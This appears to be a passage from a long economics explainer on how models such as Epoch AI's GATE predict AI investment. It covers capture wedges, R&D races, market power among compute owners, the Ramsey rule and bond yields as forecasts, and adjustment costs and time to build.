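The remaining gap is easier to understand from a private investor's position. Suppose the investor requires a 15% return and expects the additional year of automation to come ten years from now. That year is worth $12 trillion in the table. If AI companies keep a tenth of the gain, and there is an even chance that full automation never happens, the investor's expected gain is about $600 billion. The even chance comes from the brake on uncertainty, and the tenth matches the size of the brake on research returns. But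 GATE's research brake affects only the return on research, so its planner still counts the whole gain from buying chips. A company that kept a tenth of the benefits would also build fewer data centers.

These three assumptions have different implications for the two explanations. If companies keep only a tenth of the gain, society invests too little even though every investor acts sensibly, and Potlogea and Ho are right. If full automation has a 50% chance of happening, lower spending is correct, and the default simulation wrongly assumes that automation is certain. A required return of 15% might reflect real risk or overcautious lenders. Spending data alone isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

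### What the planner's economy leaves out

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper raised Fradkin's estimate only slightly. It made Benzell a little more skeptical, because he saw how much would have to happen at once. He guessed that people could do a quarter of all work remotely, and that software might in theory take over only that quarter without new machines. Even if developers immediately built AI that could do all of that work, he argued, companies would have to automate all of it by 2027, which leaves no time to build robots or reinvest the profits.

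In GATE, AI does a task as soon as it can and the task is worth the computing power. Displaced people move to new work immediately or, under the optional brake, never. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long companies take to reorganize around AI once it can do a job. Benzell and Fradkin suggested that companies might spend years on training and new procedures before their output rose, a delay that GATE does not include.

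Fradkin and Benzell also tried the public version of the model. When Fradkin reduced the gap between the computing power at which automation starts and the amount needed for all tasks, from 55% of the remaining distance to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Even when Benzell entered the most pessimistic values that the website allowed, world growth reached 10% a year by about 2030. This weakens one of Potlogea and Ho's arguments, that confident skeptics are hard to understand because growth sped up in most of their simulations. If the permitted settings never produce ordinary growth, the simulations can't show that ordinary growth is unlikely.

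Benzell mainly objected to how the model handles saving. He had advised Epoch's researchers to let users set the share of output that the world invests, much like the constant share in Solow's growth model. He thinks the planner's welfare formula does little except determine this share, and does so confusingly. Actual saving depends on government deficits, political decisions about AI and who receives the income. Automation could shift income from workers to owners of capital, whose saving habits differ. A share set by users would be easy to adjust, but investment would no longer respond to AI's payoff.

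The planner also trains each model only once, while competing companies duplicate one another's work. Benzell suggested dividing the training total among five leading developers, and guessed that this might delay progress by only about a year. GATE's own numbers imply a similar delay, since a fivefold disadvantage disappears in about 20 months if computing power gets 2.65 times cheaper every year. Fradkin thought too little research was probably a larger problem than duplication, since companies underinvest in research when they can't keep its benefits.

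Golub objected to how the model combines people and AI. The model uses one fixed number for how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others, but Golub expected the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. AI that does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, but a later version might manage or replace them. Benzell pointed out that the same number also has to apply to every pair of tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses. He recommended settings that make tasks poor substitutes for one another, because a few essential tasks could hold back the economy even if most are easy to replace.

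Other omissions make GATE's growth too slow. AI in the model does more work but never improves any other technology. The researchers left this out partly because, if AI could also raise general productivity, consumption would grow without limit under many settings, which would make the planner's welfare calculation very hard to do. For similar reasons, GATE can't represent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the rest of the economy changes little. Potlogea and Ho found that such rapid progress was possible in GATE only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

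In another outside review, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that GATE was better than earlier models of AI takeoff at representing how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories.

The planner's economy has no markets, so GATE produces no wages, interest rates or share prices. The researchers see this as a serious gap, because market prices depend on what people expect. A version with markets would predict prices that economists could compare with today's, years before anyone knows how far automation will go.

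## Private firms in place of the planner

Replacing GATE's planner with private firms need not change the spending a model predicts. In the worked example, firms buy equipment until one more dollar of it earns its user cost of 40 cents a year, and they stop at $1,500 billion. A planner who valued the output equally and faced the same required return would stop there too. *GATE* relies on this equivalence when it suggests that its planner's choices may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. Wachter and Wachter model firms directly, but their firms also keep everything their equipment produces.

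Real AI companies can't charge for every benefit they create, which gives them less reason to invest. They may also invest to take business from one another, even when that adds nothing to total output. A company large enough to move the price of computing may profit from building less of it.

### The research wedge

GATE's researchers worried mainly about research, because other firms can often use a discovery without paying the lab that made it. Their optional research wedge divides research spending by a number ξ before the planner works out what the spending will achieve. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects $100 billion of research to achieve what $10 billion really would. The researchers assume that the planner never learns otherwise. The planner makes one plan under this belief and carries it out even as research does better than expected. (The formulas that *GATE* prints for the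 effect of one more research dollar leave out a division by ξ. Read literally, they would make the wedge increase that effect, which contradicts the accompanying text.)

In Potlogea and Ho's test, a wedge of 10 barely changed AI investment for 2025, partly because research spending has diminishing returns. Its exponent in the equation for software progress is only 0.14, so dividing the budget by 10 lowers expected progress by only 28%. The expected effect of an additional dollar falls by the same percentage.

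The wedge also does not change the return on chips, and pessimism about research gives the planner a reason to buy them sooner. By default, the cost of a training run of a given size falls by a factor of 2.65 each year, which is a reason to wait. If the planner expects software to improve 28% more slowly, that factor drops to about 2.2, and slower hardware progress would lower it further.

### A wedge on the income from chips

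GATE has no such setting for chips. The nearest thing its researchers suggest is a tax on buying hardware. The worked example shows how much stronger a wedge on chips would be. Suppose owners of equipment can charge for only a share m of what it produces, and their customers get the rest for nothing. Firms then buy until m times the extra output equals the user cost, so

desired stock = z × (m × a / (r + d))^(1/(1−a))

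Keeping half the income has the same effect as doubling the user cost to 80 cents. With a at one third, the desired stock is proportional to m^1.5.

| Share of income that firms keep after AI improves | Desired stock ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 |
| 80% | 1,073 |
| 54% | about 600 |
| 50% | 530 |
| 10% | 47 |

If firms kept 54% of the income, they would not expand, even though better AI had raised z to 2.5 times its old value. If they kept 10%, they would let almost all their equipment wear out.

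The table assumes that firms kept all the income before AI improved. If they had always kept half, the $600 billion they held at the start would already reflect that, and the improvement would still raise their desired stock to $1,500 billion. A planner who counted the whole benefit would want about $4,240 billion. A constant capture share therefore does not affect the growth of spending, which Wachter and Wachter use to infer the size of the AI improvement. The required return drops out of their calculation in the same way.

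Companies at different points in the supply chain may also keep different shares of the gains. In a November 2024 talk, summarized in notes from Princeton University (2025), the economist Anton Korinek suggested that AI labs may keep little while computing power earns large rents, meaning income above what is needed to attract the investment. The wedge would then mainly affect the companies that train models, and data center owners would have a strong incentive to build.

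### Racing for a prize

Suppose a lab costs $30 billion and has a 50% chance of inventing a product worth $100 billion. Each company that builds a lab succeeds or fails independently of the others. If several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first, and the first receives the whole $100 billion.

| Number of labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected prize per lab ($ billions) | Total expected prize minus total cost ($ billions) |
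|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2 | −2.5 |

The companies' combined expected profit is highest with one lab. A second company enters anyway, because its expected prize of $37.5 billion exceeds its cost. Its entry raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which adds $25 billion in expected value. The other $12.5 billion of its prize comes out of the first company's expected winnings. A third company would expect to lose money, so it stays out.

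Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Firms can also waste effort through their choice of research problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competing firms crowd into the most valuable problems too soon. In their model, the total value of research falls to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

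Whether two labs are too many for society depends on how much of the product's value the winner keeps. If the product is worth $200 billion to society and the winner keeps half, the second lab adds an expected $50 billion of benefits for its $30 billion cost, and a third would add only $25 billion. The race then produces the best number of labs for society. If the winner's $100 billion is only a tenth of the product's value, five labs would be best for society, but the race still supports only two.

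The race also weakens if rival products are close substitutes. Suppose two successful companies would cut prices until neither made a profit. The second company would then profit only if the first failed, so its expected prize would be $25 billion and it would not enter. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, found that total research in their model did not depend on the number of firms and fell short of the social optimum. In *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, by contrast, an industry can do too much research even though each firm does too little, because too many firms enter.

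### Overinvestment in models of the AI race

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, applies contest theory to AI spending. Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions, and each invests more than the technology's benefits justify. Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, and estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic (customers buy little more when the price falls), because extra capacity then mostly moves sales from one firm to another.

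These two ratios imply very different losses if they apply to the stock of equipment in the worked example. At 1.5 times the efficient stock, or $2,250 billion, one more dollar of equipment earns 31 cents a year against a user cost of 40 cents. Output minus the cost of holding the equipment is about $40 billion a year, or 3%, lower than at the efficient stock. At three times the efficient stock, one more dollar earns 19 cents, which doesn't cover depreciation, and the loss is about $400 billion a year, or a third.

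Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that the winners will take most of the market, so the calibration estimates how large the overinvestment would be in that case. Many executives apparently believe this assumption. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS's annual report attributes the simultaneous spending of the big data-center companies to a perception that only a handful of them will dominate. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, also concludes that firms overinvest, using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. A firm that invests too much loses money, but a firm that falls behind may not survive, so each invests heavily whatever its rivals do.

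Racing can also change how companies use their computing power without changing the total. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of its choices. Labs choose only how to split it between research and serving customers. Gan takes from a published scenario the assumption that three racing labs need 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan also fits the labs' eagerness to win so that they choose to devote half their compute to research. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would stretch the 18 months to 69. The gap is so wide partly because faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab, and each lab counts only its own share of that risk.

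If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the coordinated pace. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk that its research added. Labs ordinarily do too little research when they capture little of its value, but in this model weak capture also removes the reason to race.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who install AI capacity without considering how their choices affect market prices or a risk that everyone shares. In the basic version, a planner could make people better off by coordinating a small cut in capacity. In an extension where the relative prices of different goods also respond, there is a case in which the planner would increase capacity.

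### When large firms build less

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE may overstate how fast the digital workforce grows because it leaves out market power. Large owners of computing power have a reason to keep it scarce, because each additional chip lowers the rent they earn on the chips they already own.

Suppose the owners in the worked example rent their equipment to many users at a single price. Adding 1% to the stock lowers the rent by about two thirds of a percent. A sole owner who adds equipment therefore gains only about a third of the rent it brings in, because the lower price reduces what the existing equipment earns. With several owners, rivals bear part of that loss. The table shows the result if equal-sized owners each choose their capacity while taking the others' as given, a standard model called Cournot competition.

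| Number of owners | Share of the rent on new equipment that the owner gains | Stock ($ billions) | Yearly rent per dollar of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 289 | $1.20 |
| 2 | 67% | 816 | $0.60 |
| 5 | 87% | 1,210 | $0.46 |
| Very many | 100% | 1,500 | $0.40 |

A sole owner would hold less than half the computing power that firms held before AI improved, and would charge three times what the equipment costs. With five owners, the stock would be only 19% below the competitive level. If the five companies that build most AI infrastructure behaved this way, their market power would explain very little of the nearly 70-fold gap between investment in GATE's default simulation and their own investment.

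High rents on compute can arise without anyone holding capacity back. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), AI suddenly becomes able to do a large batch of tasks before much compute exists to do them. Compute then earns far more than other capital, so all new investment goes into it until the returns are equal. High rents last only if something stops firms from adding capacity.

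Market power can also raise spending on better AI. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in the existing product market reduces innovation compared with monopoly, because a monopolist can keep more of the profit from an improvement. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and renewable energy, similarly finds that competition between two developers can lower the private return to a more capable system, so a dominant developer has a stronger reason to expand its computing power. A monopolist may still spend too little. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, in *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, found that monopoly slows technical progress below the efficient rate in the case of natural resources, while a race for patents can make progress too fast.

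GATE's loop also depends on automation raising output, which then pays for more chips. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) describes an economy where a single firm is the only seller and the only employer. When machines can work without people, the firm replaces workers and earns more profit while total production falls. Barkan does not present this as a real economy, but in such an economy automation would leave less output to reinvest.

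The dominant force may change as the industry develops. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model companies whose AI improves with user feedback. If a company collects data faster than its old data lose value, an evenly divided market tips toward a single winner. Companies would then have reason to overbuild before a winner emerged, and the winner could later profit from letting capacity shrink.

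## Interest rates and the wish to keep consumption steady

Firms in the worked example can raise any amount of money at a required return of 15%. That money has to come from people who consume less than they earn, and people who expect AI to make them rich have little reason to save. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend, which makes equipment more expensive to hold.

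### The Ramsey rule

Economists describe this with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose a household can either spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Under GATE's satisfaction formula, another dollar adds satisfaction in proportion to c^(−η), where c is consumption. The household is indifferent between spending and lending when

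(c this year)^(−η) = e^(−β) × (1 + interest rate) × (c next year)^(−η)

The left side is the satisfaction from spending the dollar now. The right side is the satisfaction from spending the repayment next year, scaled down for impatience (β). Rearranging gives, approximately,

real interest rate = β + η × growth in consumption per person

Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $60,000 next year. If η is 1, a dollar next year is worth only five sixths as much to it as a dollar today, so it needs $1.20 back for each dollar it lends. With impatience of 1% a year, it needs an interest rate of about 21%. If it expected its spending to grow by only 2%, a rate of 3% would be enough. Saving moves money from a poorer year to a richer one, so it becomes less attractive the faster the household's income grows.

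GATE's planner weighs consumption against investment by the same rule. With the default settings (β of 5%, η of 1.45), the planner requires a return of about 8% when consumption per person grows by 2% a year. In the default run, output grows by 23% in 2027. If consumption grew that fast, the planner would require a return of about 38%. At that rate, an additional $50 trillion of income five years from now is worth $10 trillion today, compared with $39 trillion at 5%.

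### One industry and the whole world

The world as a whole can't borrow from anyone, so it has to pay for chips out of its own output. In GATE, world output starts at $110 trillion, of which people consume about $80 trillion. If AI spending rose to $25 trillion and other investment stayed the same, consumption would drop to about $55 trillion. An extra dollar of consumption would then be worth about 70% more to people than it is now. If consumption recovered a year later, it would grow by more than 40%, and by the Ramsey rule the interest rate would be well above 50%. The planner could cut other investment instead, but most of that replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If the planner cut it by $25 trillion, 5% to 6% of the world's other capital would wear out in a year without being replaced.

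A closed economy has to finance all its own investment. A single industry can finance its investment much more easily because it can draw on everyone's savings. Wachter and Wachter assume what they call an "open economy", in which global investors supply AI firms with as much money as the firms want at a given return. This assumption is reasonable for the $900 billion expansion in the worked example, which is about 3% of what the world saves in a year.

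If all $900 billion came out of other capital, which *GATE* puts at $450 trillion, other firms would have to reduce their demand for capital by 0.2%. By a rough calculation, with a user cost of 12 cents on the dollar in the rest of the economy and a capital share of one third, an interest rate rise of less than 0.02 percentage points would be enough. The real effect would be larger because other firms would not adjust that smoothly within a year, but it would have to be dozens of times larger to reach one percentage point.

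Even a full-point rise in the interest rate would have little effect on AI firms, because chips wear out so quickly. Depreciation makes up 25 cents of the firms' 40-cent user cost, so raising the required return from 15% to 16% increases that cost by only 2.5%, and their desired capital stock falls from $1,500 billion to about $1,445 billion. In the rest of the economy, where the user cost is 12 cents, the same point raises the cost by 8% and cuts the desired capital stock by 11%. Economists call it crowding out when one borrower's demand raises the interest rate and other borrowers invest less.

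Interest rates could rise much further if people expected AI to enrich the whole world. Savers everywhere would then want a higher return, so the AI industry, whatever its size, could no longer borrow at an unchanged world rate. Suppose expected consumption growth rose from 2% to 20% a year. With η at 1, the interest rate would rise by 18 percentage points. If investors still wanted the same extra return for risk, the user cost in the example would rise from 40 to 58 cents, and the desired stock would be about $860 billion. Firms would expand their stock by $260 billion instead of $900 billion.

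That calculation raises the cost of equipment but holds its benefit fixed. An AI boom strong enough to raise world growth to 20% would probably also make equipment far more productive than the example assumes. The cost and benefit have to be solved for together, which is the main reason to model the whole economy.

### How much η matters

The result is sensitive to η. In the same example, GATE's default of 1.45 gives a rise of 26 points and a desired stock of roughly $700 billion. At about 1.9, firms would not expand at all.

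Economists disagree about the value of η. *GATE* cites a survey of 2,735 published estimates whose average for the United States implies an η of about 1.7. *GATE* uses a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift consumption between years, and people in the simulation become very rich. Users can set η anywhere from 1 to 6, and *GATE* lists it among the settings that change how aggressively the planner invests.

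The Ramsey rule shows how strong this setting is once AI can do every task. Returns on equipment then stop falling as the stock grows, so technology fixes the return, and the rule gives the growth rate instead:

growth = (return − β) / η

Suppose a dollar of equipment produces 70 cents of output a year and loses 30 cents to depreciation, a return of 40%. The table uses GATE's impatience of 5% to show how fast such an economy would grow and how much of its output people would reinvest in equipment.

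| η | Yearly growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.45 | 24% | 77% |
| 3 | 12% | 60% |
| 6 | 6% | 51% |

Across the range of values GATE permits, growth differs by a factor of six, but investment falls by less than half because even the slowest-growing economy has to spend 43% of its output replacing worn-out equipment.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If rapid growth raises interest rates, economists might be able to infer from those rates whether investors expect rapid growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply the Ramsey rule to growth of 30% a year and get a real interest rate of 31%. They also consider the prospect of AI causing human extinction, which would raise rates too because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

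One study tested the link between growth and interest rates using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are real rates. These bonds go back to 1985 in the United Kingdom, 1991 in Canada, 1995 in Australia and 1999 in the United States. Faster growth tended to follow higher real yields over the next 10 to 20 years. A second dataset of professional forecasters' expectations for 89 countries gave similar results. The history is short, with only two to four separate decades per country, and the study acknowledges that its data points overlap. Growth in these countries also varied by only a few points, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size at 30% growth.

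In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives a formula for how likely investors would have to think transformative AI is before bond yields moved noticeably. It treats two extreme outcomes, "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (an end to scarcity), as the same for a bondholder, because in both cases the repayment is worth nothing to its owner. Lenders who see a 10% chance of either outcome within ten years will pay about 10% less for a ten-year bond, which adds about one percentage point to its yearly yield. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases.

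| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond matures | Points added to a 10-year yield | Points added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

*US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, lists US real yields of 2.78% at ten years and 3.19% at thirty on November 23, 2026. On this theory, investors can't have seen a 25% chance of doom or bliss within ten years, because that would account for the entire ten-year yield and leave nothing for impatience or ordinary growth. A 25% chance within thirty years would account for only a third of the thirty-year yield. So long-term rates are weak evidence against transformative AI in the next few decades, but much better evidence that bond investors don't expect it soon.

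### Why yields might stay low anyway

Several objections challenge the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell. If AI brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could be worth as much to people after they become rich as it was before, and savers would not need a higher return. The same happens if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors' and everyone gets richer together. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

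Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poorer. In Chow and colleagues' rule for uncertain growth, the interest rate falls by η²/2 times the variance of growth. If expected growth is 10%, impatience is 1% and η is 2, the ordinary rule gives a rate of 21%. A standard deviation of 20 points in yearly growth lowers it to 13%, and one of 30 points lowers it to 3%, about where real yields are now. Such uncertainty is enormous by historical standards but may be less unusual for AI. Wachter and Wachter's model of uncertain AI booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a point.

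Interest rates also depend on who receives the growth. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which people differ and AI can automate most labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, while the additional return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A company building data centers in that economy would face a higher required return while bond yields fell, so anyone using bond yields to judge the cost of AI investment would think it was falling when it was rising.

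By contrast, an earlier model by the same economist combines high interest rates with a strong incentive to build. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect whoever is wealthy when transformative AI arrives to control more of its labor, so they compete to build up wealth before then. One-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. But households accept a lower return on productive capital, because owning it also improves their position in the competition.

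Theory allows yields to rise or fall on AI news, so researchers have looked at how bond markets reacted. Andrews and Farboodi examined 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek released major models. On average, US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for the next 15 trading days. In their model, this implies that investors lowered their growth forecasts, their estimates of the probability of doom or bliss, or both.

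This could happen even if investors thought AI was improving quickly, as long as they had expected the new models to be better still. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The study measures each change from 15 trading days before a release, and 15 windows of a month and a half, placed end to end, would fill most of the trading days in two years. Ordinary news about inflation or the economy could easily have come out during them.

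### Real yields in 2026

Real yields have since risen substantially. According to *US-Anleihen*, the ten-year real yield in late November 2026 was about a percentage point higher than a year before. On November 19, the Treasury auctioned ten-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002. The ten-year real yield reached its record high of 4.41% in January 2000, in the last months of the dot-com boom.

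If higher growth forecasts caused the whole one-point rise, the Ramsey rule with η at 1 would imply that expected annual growth was one point higher for a decade. That would be a large revision for an ordinary forecaster, but tiny compared with the growth in GATE.

AI may have had little to do with the recent rise in the US natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would hold once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in four daily estimates, based on bond prices, over the three days around each major AI release. Over the first half of the decade, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle. News about government deficits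 explained about a fifth of it, and meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explained none.

The method would miss investors who changed their minds gradually, for example by watching AI companies' revenue grow. The data also end in 2025, before most of the recent borrowing by AI companies.

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about whether AI pushes interest rates up or down. Michael Barr, a governor, argues that the natural rate rises because AI increases the demand for capital and households expecting higher wages save less. He has slightly raised his own estimate of that rate. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, who has also served as a governor, stress that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Federal Reserve keep rates lower. Barr's argument combines the Ramsey rule with the demand for chips. Warsh and Miran's argument depends on the economy's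 capacity growing faster than spending, which is less likely if people start spending their future income early.

Many investors now blame rising bond yields directly on AI companies' borrowing. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (August 2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. A BlackRock strategist called the competition for capital nearly unprecedented in recent times. According to Business Standard's *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields*, the analyst Matt King argued that these companies' spending was no longer "free" now that they had to borrow.

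When a company pays for a data center from its own cash, that cash no longer goes to shareholders or into the bond market, so the savings available to everyone else shrink by the same amount. The effect on interest rates therefore depends on the rise in the companies' total investment. For the five largest builders, Wachter and Wachter put the increase from 2025 to 2026 at about $375 billion, slightly more than 1% of what the world saves in a year. By comparison, CNA puts the US government's 2026 deficit at $1.9 trillion, although only an increase in that deficit would push yields up further.

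An increase of that size could have raised yields slightly, particularly if bond buyers were slow to absorb so many new corporate bonds, but it looks too small to explain a full percentage point. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December, and CNA's sources cite strong US growth and the end of central banks' bond buying. AI affects some of these causes too, since data center spending is part of that growth, and nobody has yet convincingly separated the effects.

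King expects real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that is pushing them up. If the worked example is a fair guide, other borrowers would cut back long before AI companies did, since a one-point rise in the interest rate barely changes how much equipment AI companies want. There are some signs that this is already happening. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that, without AI, corporate investment in equipment would have been shrinking in late 2025. Crowding out could explain this, but so could weak demand for everything except AI.

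## Construction times and the rising cost of building fast

Even if savers supplied as much money as AI firms wanted at 15%, firms in the worked example could not install $1,050 billion of equipment in one year, because chip factories, construction crews and power companies can't expand that quickly. Some modelers represent this limit by making equipment more expensive the faster firms buy it. Others assume a fixed delay between paying for equipment and using it.

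### Paying more to build faster

A company in a hurry pays overtime, outbids rivals for scarce parts and turns to suppliers it would normally avoid. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. The standard formula, usually associated with a 1982 paper by the economist Fumio Hayashi, makes it grow with the square of purchases:

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

Here I is the equipment bought in a year, valued at its ordinary price, K is the existing stock, and a is a number of years that sets how expensive haste is. *GATE* uses this formula for buildings and ordinary machines, with a at one year. Buying half as much equipment as already exists then costs 25% more than the ordinary price, and buying as much as already exists costs 50% more. (The appendix describes this setting as losing about 70% of the money when a year's spending equals the whole stock. The formula gives a loss of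 27%, so 70% is closer to the share that survives.)

For computing hardware, *GATE* has a steeper formula:

total cost = K / (χ × a) × ((1 + a × I / K)^χ − 1)

If the exponent χ is 2, this is the same as the quadratic formula. The table shows the price a buyer pays under three settings, as a multiple of the ordinary price.

| Equipment bought in a year, as a share of the stock | Quadratic, a = 1 year | χ = 3, a = 1 year | GATE's presets: χ = 4, a = 2 years |
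|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 39 |

In the worked example, firms with $600 billion of equipment buy another $1.05 trillion worth in the first year. That would cost about $2 trillion under the quadratic formula and $4 trillion with an exponent of 3. With GATE's presets it would cost $31 trillion, more than a quarter of world output, so firms would have to spread the purchase over many years.

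The evidence for the presets is thin. The two-year timescale comes from John VerWey's study of 635 chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. GATE's researchers infer that the industry can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs, but VerWey's figures are construction times and don't show what a company would pay to finish sooner. The exponent isn't based on any direct measurement. The researchers reason that it should be well above the 2 they use for ordinary capital because the supply chain for AI chips is intricate and hard to expand.

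They let users choose an exponent from 3 to 5 and a timescale from one to four years. Across these settings, the cost of doubling the stock in a year, before depreciation, ranges from 2.3 to 156 times the ordinary price. Estimates of the timescale vary even for ordinary capital, on which economists have decades of data. One study of the British economy puts it between one and three years, and another reports estimates from 0.1 to 10.

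### What the extra cost does to spending

A buyer keeps buying until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. In GATE, the last unit costs (1 + a × I / K)^(χ−1) times the ordinary price, where I is all purchases, including replacements, and K is the installed stock. Since 30% of the hardware wears out each year, the planner has to buy that much to keep the stock level. At that rate, with the preset values, the last dollar's worth of hardware costs $4.10. The stock therefore shrinks unless the planner values installed hardware at more than four times its ordinary price.

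The steep formula slows the growth of hardware much more than the growth of spending. If installed hardware is worth 8 times its ordinary price, the planner buys half the existing stock in a year and spends 1.9 times what the whole stock would ordinarily cost. If it is worth 64 times its ordinary price, the planner buys one and a half times the existing stock and spends 32 times what the whole stock would ordinarily cost. From the first case to the second, hardware purchases triple and spending rises 17-fold.

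GATE's printed starting values make building fast very expensive from the beginning, which may be part of the reason its default run has the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The hardware available for running AI would cost only about $10 billion at GATE's starting price, while yearly spending on hardware starts at $200 billion. Under GATE's formula, that $200 billion buys about $13 billion worth of hardware, and the rest is the added cost of building quickly. These figures use the printed values, and Epoch AI's program may set the starting stock differently.

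### Why the formulas predict a slowdown

Wachter and Wachter object that under standard adjustment costs, spending jumps after a single improvement in AI and then its growth slows, however slowly firms adjust. Actual growth has instead sped up, with capital spending by the five largest builders of AI infrastructure rising by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 imply another 98%.

Firms have the most to gain from building on the first day, when equipment is scarcest. Instead of using the cost formula, Wachter and Wachter assume that from 2029 on, firms close one third of the gap between their actual and desired stock each year. In the worked example, the gap is $900 billion. Firms spend $450 billion in the first year, of which $300 billion adds to the stock and $150 billion replaces existing equipment. In the second year they spend $425 billion, with $200 billion for additions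 and $225 billion for replacement. In the third year they spend $408 billion, and spending keeps falling toward the $375 billion needed for replacement.

If firms close the gap more slowly than their equipment wears out, spending rises each year. When they close 10% of the gap each year, spending jumps from $150 billion to $240 billion, then rises to $254 billion and $266 billion. But the increases get smaller every year, so even a very slow adjustment doesn't produce the pattern in the data.

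Wachter and Wachter leave finding the right formula to future research, noting that manufacturing lead times and electricity supply matter a lot in this industry. Their estimate of how much AI has improved doesn't depend on the formula, because it uses total spending over four years.

### Time to build

In 1982, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a model of business cycles around construction delays, which they called "time to build". In their model, a project takes several quarters, firms pay for it in installments, and it produces nothing until the last stage is finished.

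Suppose the projects in the worked example take two years, and firms pay for land, buildings and power equipment in the first year and for servers in the second. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Alphabet as saying that about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centers and 65% to servers and networking equipment. The table applies that split to each project.

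| Year | Spending if firms close a third of the gap each year ($ billions) | Spending if projects take two years ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 465 |
| 2 | 425 | 814 |
| 3 | 408 | 375 |
| 4 | 397 | 375 |

In the first year, firms pay 35% of the $1,050 billion cost of the equipment they need, plus the cost of servers for replacement projects they had already begun. In the second year, they pay the large bill for the new servers. If projects took three years and firms paid in equal installments, spending would be $450 billion, $525 billion and $600 billion before dropping to $375 billion. With a fixed delay, a single improvement in AI can therefore cause spending to rise for a few years.

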